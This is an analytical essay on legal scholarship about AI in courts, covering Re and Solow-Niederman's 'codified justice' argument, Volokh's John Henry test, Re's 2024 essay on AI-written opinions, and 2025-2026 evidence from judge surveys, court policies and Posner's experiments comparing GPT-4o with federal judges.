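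A division of labor would reserve some work for humans. A judge might receive a risk score and be free to ignore it, or software might find certain facts and leave the judge to apply the law to them. In an appellate court, humans might make the rules and machines apply them. By 2019, AI was being used in decisions before and after trial but not in the trial itself, and Re and Solow-Niederman think that respect for juries could help keep it out. They don't count on this lasting, because AI might erode that respect, among other values.

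Re's work on precedent gives another reason for caution about this division. A judge who decides whether the hypothetical phone ruling covers tablets is applying a rule but also helping to settle what the rule is. If lower courts narrow precedents as often as Re says, machines that applied rules would also do some of the rule-making.

The last response is for government to shape the market. Courts and agencies buy this software, so they can influence what companies make. They could buy only from nonprofits, develop a public program, or require transparency and fairness from bidders. But detailed requirements would soon go out of date, and vague ones would give way to the same pressure for cheap, uniform decisions. Re and Solow-Niederman therefore want legislatures to give a lasting role to independent institutions committed to existing legal values.

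They mention Allegheny County, which consulted independent ethicists before adopting a program that helps screen child welfare calls, and published a summary of their analysis. They also mention a California law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. Local courts would have chosen their tools from a list that a statewide council had validated, but voters rejected the law in 2020 before it took effect.

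In their abstract, Re and Solow-Niederman call a greater government role in the market the "single most promising response", but they later say that a division of labor may be the most auspicious one. The two claims are compatible, since the article recommends combining all four responses and a government could insist on human involvement in whatever it buys. The harder problem is that their preferred answer relies on officials to resist cheap, standardized justice. By their own argument, those officials have strong reasons to want it, especially if they have a backlog of cases to clear.

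### Volokh's case for accepting AI judges

A few months earlier, Re's UCLA colleague Eugene Volokh had taken a much more welcoming view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). In a footnote, Volokh gives special thanks to Re "for the conversation that helped prompt this essay". He doesn't say what Re said, but the two had evidently discussed the subject by early 2019. Parson and Solow-Niederman also commented on the essay.

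Volokh imagines software that writes legal briefs that regularly beat those of human lawyers. He thinks people should evaluate such a system by what it produces, whether or not it reasons as a human does. An AI judge would have to write opinions explaining its decisions, because bare results wouldn't be credible.

He proposes a test named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers complete the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the work without knowing which is the computer's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, and it doesn't have to be perfect because the people it would replace aren't. A program considered for the Supreme Court would face stronger competition than one considered for a state trial court, since the usual Supreme Court nominees are experienced appellate judges.

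For questions of law, the panel of experts would grade the opinions by persuasiveness. A program that can write a strong brief for either side can also compare the two and adopt the more persuasive one. If the experts find its argument persuasive, Volokh says, they have concluded that the result is correct. He would start AI as an assistant that drafts opinions for human judges. If the judges kept adopting its drafts, it could be promoted to deciding cases, as a law firm promotes a good associate to partner. That promotion would probably require constitutional changes. Volokh also takes the risk of hacking seriously.

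Volokh is right to compare AI with actual judges, and Re and Solow-Niederman also admit that human judging has serious defects. His argument from persuasiveness is weaker. A skilled advocate can make a bad argument convincing, and a program that produces thousands of opinions could repeat the same convincing mistake in all of them.

The main disagreement is over whether the standard for good judging will stay the same. In Volokh's test, the program has to meet the standards the experts already hold. Re and Solow-Niederman think that living with AI judges would change those standards. After twenty years of quick, uniform decisions, a panel might find a merciful opinion less persuasive than today's experts would, and the program would pass partly because it had influenced the panel.

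But Volokh also describes a kind of AI that creates difficulties for Re and Solow-Niederman's argument from cost, which assumes that individual attention will stay expensive. A program that can write a persuasive opinion about one person's circumstances makes that attention cheap, and language models have brought such a program much closer since 2019. It could consider a defendant's letter of apology as easily as an arrest record. Courts might then have less financial reason to prefer codified justice. The worries about trust and public participation would remain, because they concern who is judging as well as how.

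### Crootof on lock-in, and Madison's review

Many people who reject AI judges are comfortable with AI that assists human judges. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, told the Los Angeles Review of Books that fully replacing human judges was far-fetched and undesirable, but that software might help judges as an autopilot helps fly a plane. In a response to a draft article by Wu, Crootof argues that judges who use such software may trust it too much or too little, and that a poor interface can make either problem worse. Crootof thanked Re and Solow-Niederman for suggestions on the response.

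Crootof's main concern is "technological–legal lock-in", in which translating a legal rule into an algorithm makes the rule even harder to change. The common law, which judges build up case by case, already leans toward the past because of precedent. Crootof fears that if courts add AI to it, the law will stagnate and so lose legitimacy. This concern develops Re and Solow-Niederman's point about programs that don't change with the times, and it applies directly to the division of labor they find promising.

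The history of phone searches illustrates the risk. If courts had built the 1973 rule on searching arrested people into software, the program might have gone on to approve searches of their smartphones, with no lower-court judges to object.

But an official can update software in every court on the same day, much faster than waiting for judges to retire. Whether the law stops developing would then depend on who has the authority to order updates and how readily they use it. Crootof also assumed that AI was poorly suited to applying ambiguous rules and balancing values, which was truer of systems in 2019 than it is of current language models. A model given recent decisions could follow changes in the law without anyone rewriting a rule in code, but it might still be slow to start a change.

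Michael Madison, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell, praised it as an excellent and pragmatic framework. He wrote that "Little of the material is fully novel", and traced its themes to earlier work by Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen and more recent work by Crootof. He thought its strength was bringing existing ideas together unusually clearly. That seems fair, since complaints about opaque and biased algorithms were common by 2019. The argument about changing values is more distinctive, and would also take the longest to test.

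Madison applies the framework to soccer, where officials can now review video during a match. The video generally settles whether a team has scored, but for a possible penalty kick or ejection it only informs the referee's decision. Soccer has therefore divided the labor, leaving some of the most serious calls to human discretion. Madison thinks video could still push refereeing toward codified justice, because people have long expected soccer referees to be fair as well as accurate. He considers it too soon to say whether this would be good for the game.

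## The 2024 essay on AI-written opinions and what courts have done since

Re's *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, published by the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024, grew out of a symposium the review held in 2023. The essay opens with a remark by the English appeal judge Colin Birss, who said in September 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and had put its paragraph into a judgment. Birss already knew what the paragraph ought to say, and he called the tool "jolly useful".

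ChatGPT runs on a *large language model*, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, and so can write about almost anything. Re calls drafting or revising texts with such tools *artificial authorship*. He assumes that these tools will become very good and that most courts and litigants will have them, then asks what would happen to judicial opinions.

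### Why Re turned to writing

The 2019 article was mostly about software that decides cases. By 2024, Re thought that talk of robot judges had distracted from the nearer prospect of human judges writing with AI. Many objections to AI judges weaken when a human stays involved, because the judge still has a claim to political legitimacy, can feel empathy, and lives in the society that the ruling affects.

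Opinions matter more to courts than explanations do to most other parts of government. A statute takes effect whatever its sponsors said about it, but a court combines its directive with its justification. When an appellate court sends a case back "for proceedings consistent with this opinion", the trial judge has to read the opinion to find out what to do. A holding also takes much or all of its content from the reasons around it. In the hypothetical phone case, later protection for tablets could depend on whether the court wrote mainly about private data or about the owner being handcuffed. A tool that only improves an opinion's wording may therefore change the law.

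Lawyers also expect the deciding court to give the justification itself, even if one of the parties could have supplied it. Re admits that judges have never followed this ideal very strictly. They borrow from briefs and from each other, and clerks draft most opinions. He compares a judge's chambers to a painter's studio, where the master directs the apprentices and signs the work.

### A case run through Re's table

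Re divides an appellate decision into a rule, a result and an opinion, and asks how much AI contributes to each.

| | Independence | Guidance | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Judge crafts the rule alone | AI proposes or assesses a rule, and the judge reviews it | AI selects or crafts the rule |
| Result | Judge decides who wins alone | AI proposes or assesses a result, and the judge reviews it | AI decides who wins |
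| Opinion | Judge drafts and revises alone | AI proposes or assesses a draft, and the judge reviews it | AI writes the opinion |

Suppose the police arrest a man and search his tablet without a warrant. A judge decides without help that he should win, which is independence on the result. She then asks an AI tool how broadly to state the rule. It suggests one version for all tablets and another for tablets whose owners are in custody, and she chooses the second, which is guidance on the rule. Finally, she has the tool write the opinion and signs it after a quick read, which is close to delegation.

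Her use of AI could also spread from drafting the opinion to deciding the case. Suppose she had settled both the result and the rule herself and wanted help only with the wording. A precedent that she can't convincingly distinguish keeps coming up in the draft, and she changes her mind about who should win. Judges already complain that some opinions "will not write", and Re imagines them saying that one "wouldn't AI-write".

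Re expected guidance on opinions to have the most practical effect soon. He thought AI would be "lucid and charming" well before anyone could trust it to make decisions on its own.

### What easier writing does to judges

Good prose takes a judge a lot of time to write, and AI can produce it quickly. She could use the hours she saves to check that her decisions are right. But people often consume more of something when it becomes easier to get, so she might use the time to make her opinions more entertaining and improve her reputation.

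Courts could also use AI to explain many decisions that now come with a single line or no explanation. The losing party would get a readable explanation, though it might have little to do with the court's actual reasons. Re reuses the Rolling Stones example from 2019 to make this point.

Re expects weak writers to gain the most, citing a study by Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz in which the people who scored lower on legal tasks improved most with AI. He also expects livelier and more varied opinions, because a judge can ask for any tone she likes. The evidence for variety is weaker, and Re cites an experiment in which writing with one model made different authors' work more alike.

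Re argues that AI can both help and hinder a judge's deliberation. It can find an argument that a poor litigant's lawyer missed, or attack a draft as a bold clerk would. But judges sometimes discover that a decision is wrong when they struggle to write the opinion, and this will happen less often once a tool can produce a plausible opinion for almost any decision. Relying on AI may also harm a judge's character. An angry judge who has AI make all his opinions courteous may set a good public example without practicing courtesy himself.

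One remedy Re suggests is to keep judges from using strong writing tools until they have worked through the opposing arguments. This is sensible but would be hard to enforce, since nobody outside chambers can see whether a judge considered the arguments first.

### How readers might respond

In the most hopeful of Re's three scenarios, AI perfects the adversarial system, in which each side makes its best case and the court decides between them. A poor defendant could file a brief as good as a large company's, perhaps with an AI lawyer that the court provides. The better argument would then win more often, or everyone would see that the law had no clear answer.

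Re also proposes requiring a dissent from every judicial opinion, written by a neutrally tested AI tool, even if no human judge wanted to dissent. If the court received the dissent before deciding, the judges would have to consider it, and if the court published it, readers could see where the judges had shaded the facts or the law. Trial judges, who sit alone, would face dissents for the first time. Automated dissents might also show that some unanimous rulings were harder than they looked.

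A tool that can argue well for any position would also write a strong dissent from a correct decision. Readers would learn that the case had another side, but not whether the judges were wrong. Re recognizes that his hopeful scenario depends on good arguments bringing out the truth, an assumption that fails in his other two scenarios.

In one scenario, AI-written opinions split readers into factions. An opinion on gun rights could appeal so skillfully to conservatives or to liberals that each side became surer of itself. A legislature could require courts' AI tools to write for a legal audience or for people with moderate views, but Re thinks this would probably intrude on judicial independence, much as a ban on hiring witty clerks would.

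In the other, people stop reading the reasons. If both sides of every case come with an excellent opinion, reading the opinions doesn't help anyone decide who is right. People would look instead at who voted for the result, which interest groups liked it, and what commentators they trust said about its consequences. The first of the essay's two paradoxes is that an abundance of legal reasoning could end people's reliance on it. Re argues that law has always depended on persuasive argument being scarce. Fighting a clear rule is hard when someone has to spend weeks inventing a respectable case against it, and AI removes most of that work.

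The essay makes a better case that opinions will lose their power to persuade than that people will stop reading them. Re may be right about the general public, most of whom don't read opinions now. But lawyers and lower-court judges will still have to read an opinion to know what the law is, even if they don't trust its reasoning, because by Re's own account the opinion contains the rule.

### Why courts might refuse the tools

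The second paradox is that courts will badly want tools that weaken their authority. AI makes a judge's work easier and faster, but it also lets ordinary people understand, criticize and even write sophisticated opinions.

Re also distinguishes AI from a law clerk on this basis. Clerks changed judging too, but the public regards them as experts, and few people have one. Almost anyone can ask a chatbot for an opinion reaching the opposite conclusion. Readers who use AI every day would easily imagine a judge asking it to justify whatever she had already decided. Re cites an experiment with messages promoting vaccination, in which people found AI-written messages effective but valued them less when they knew AI had written them.

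Judges might therefore promise not to use AI, at least until the public gets used to it. To make the promise credible, they could return to the old practice of ruling aloud from the bench right after argument. Human authorship could even become a permanent part of their professional ethic. Re compares such judges to chess grandmasters, whom people still admire although a computer can beat any of them.

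A chess fan loses nothing when a grandmaster misses the best move, but a litigant might lose a case because the judge refused to use AI. Judges would need to show that they offer something AI lacks, and Re expects them to call it wisdom. By that they could mean moral judgment, practical sense, or a feeling for how a ruling will look in fifty years. Re takes these qualities seriously and thinks AI did not reliably have them when he wrote the essay. But judges are often unwise, and they have an interest in keeping their jobs. He warns of a "rhetoric of wisdom" that defends their position and could displace wisdom itself.

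### What judges did in 2025 and 2026

Re doesn't appear to have published anything on AI since the essay, though he may have mentioned it in a blog post. Others have since collected evidence relevant to his predictions.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey sent to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 responded. More than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30 percent. Among the 110 who answered the question about tasks, two used AI to draft documents for filing in a case, such as opinions and orders, and three used it to edit them. Five said AI informed their decisions, and two said it made decisions.

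So the use that Re thought most imminent was among the rarest. His table has no separate category for research, although he says in a footnote that guidance could include finding relevant cases. The numbers are uncertain because judges who draft with AI may prefer not to say so, some didn't know what their clerks were doing, and only six appellate judges replied. They may also be out of date, since this field changes a lot in a year. In *Against AI-Shaming v2*, dated 4 December 2026, Lessig (2026) discussed "the rise of AI written judicial opinions".

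Courts have not settled on a common rule. In Jaitley and colleagues' survey, a third of judges allowed AI in their chambers, a fifth formally banned it and about a quarter had no official policy. California lets each of its courts ban generative AI in chambers. According to Ho and Martin's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026), the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that cautions against delegating core judicial functions, but did not publish it. Re had expected that courts might require judges to disclose their use of AI, but an unpublished policy does little to help the public identify purely human work. Pemberton's *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (2026) reports on a panel of three judges who discussed the shortcomings of disclosure rules. The article, published on the blog of the legal software company Everlaw,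 favors practical limits within chambers over blanket bans.

Two federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders that contained invented material. Ho and Martin write that one order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants.

A Texas election case comes closer to Re's second paradox. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the survey, presided over the trial, which had about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. In *Judging AI*, he describes using the case to test whether AI could find documents and summarize testimony, and he concludes that it can help judges in several ways. When the case reached the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, Judge Edith Jones brought up a newspaper interview in which he had discussed using AI on a Texas election case, though she wasn't certain it was this one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit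 Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) recounts her warning that the public must not come to think judges outsource their judgment.

British judges also differ. Birss was enthusiastic, but a study of twelve judges, five from the UK Supreme Court, found them "almost uniformly sceptical", according to Village Magazine.

The U.S. Supreme Court "is not using AI because it would be insecure," Justice Barrett told an audience in Arkansas in May 2026, as Fischer (2026) reported in *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* for Bloomberg Law. Security is a more ordinary reason than any Re gives. But Barrett added that people could therefore trust that AI had not generated the justices' opinions, which appeals to the authority of human authorship, much as Re predicted. If the Court obtains a secure system and still does not use AI, security will no longer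 explain its decision, and Re's explanation will look stronger.

Neal Katyal, who argued against President Trump's tariffs before the Court, prepared with an AI model trained on 25 years of Supreme Court papers. He said it predicted some of the justices' questions "almost verbatim". When Justice Sotomayor was told of a system that predicts the Court's decisions, she said its success showed the justices were "way too predictable". Re's work on personal precedent suggests that such predictions are possible because each justice leaves a long public record of commitments.

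Re foresaw an arms race in which judges use AI to sound more persuasive and the public grows more cynical. At the Supreme Court, the race is between lawyers and judges, and only the lawyers are using AI to compete. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) points out that lawyers have more freedom and money to experiment with AI. Ho and Martin think that banning judges from using AI worsens this imbalance, because judges who never use it will struggle to spot the weaknesses in work that litigants prepare with it. They recommend a secure system in which judges can try out and compare the leading models. Re describes judges abstaining from AI but says little about this drawback.

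### Posner's experiments and whether AI can decide

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has compared AI with human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 federal judges. The facts came from a real prosecution at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025).

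The experiment used four versions of a case, varying whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. A judge who simply follows precedent should respond only to the second difference. GPT-4o did this, as law students had in an earlier run of the experiment. The federal judges did the opposite, responding to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

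The result fits the 2019 prediction that AI would favor codified justice, though cost was not a factor here. A model may give a defendant's letter of apology no weight even when it can read the letter.

A second experiment used a dispute over which jurisdiction's law should apply. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the governing rules consistently and made no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner. The experiment counted any departure from the law as an error, but where the law is a flexible standard, some departures may have been discretion that the law allows.

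Posner doesn't conclude that AI should replace judges. He noted that law students are rigid in the same way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision, which is close to Re's worry about automated explanations. Models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and leave out much of what influenced the judges. He still expects judges to rely on AI more and more, often without saying so.

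According to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the first study showed either the judges' fallibility or "their superior wisdom". Re's warning applies here. The judges let sympathy affect an appeal in which it was legally irrelevant, and calling that wisdom would require showing that their decisions were better, not just that humans made them.

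These findings count against Re's expectation that AI would write well long before it could decide reliably. He was right about the writing. University of Chicago Law School reports that AI opinions can be hard to tell from human ones, and Ho and Martin describe a blind comparison in which contract law professors preferred AI's answers to their colleagues' about 75 percent of the time. But *Judge AI*, released in January 2025, a month after Re's essay, found that GPT-4o already followed precedent more faithfully than federal judges did. In cases where the law points to an answer, AI could decide reliably almost as soon as it could write well.

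Cases with no clear answer are harder to assess, and appellate courts see many of them. A Vanderbilt experiment asked five leading AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side would be fully compensated. When not told that the user was a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*. Neither answer is a legal mistake, since the disagreement is about what contracts are for. But if courts delegated such choices, the outcome could depend on which company's model they had bought. Re had assumed that differences between tools would matter less than having one at all, which may be true of the quality of their prose but isn't true of advice like this.

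Models can also make mistakes that a good judge would catch. When Ho and Martin put an invented holding into a question about a real case, the model accepted it and reasoned from it. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, who consulted AI about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", still wouldn't ask it to decide the case. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, he says that doing so just feels wrong and calls this the "ick factor". Judges now have more reason to worry about whether AI should decide cases than about whether it can apply a clear rule.
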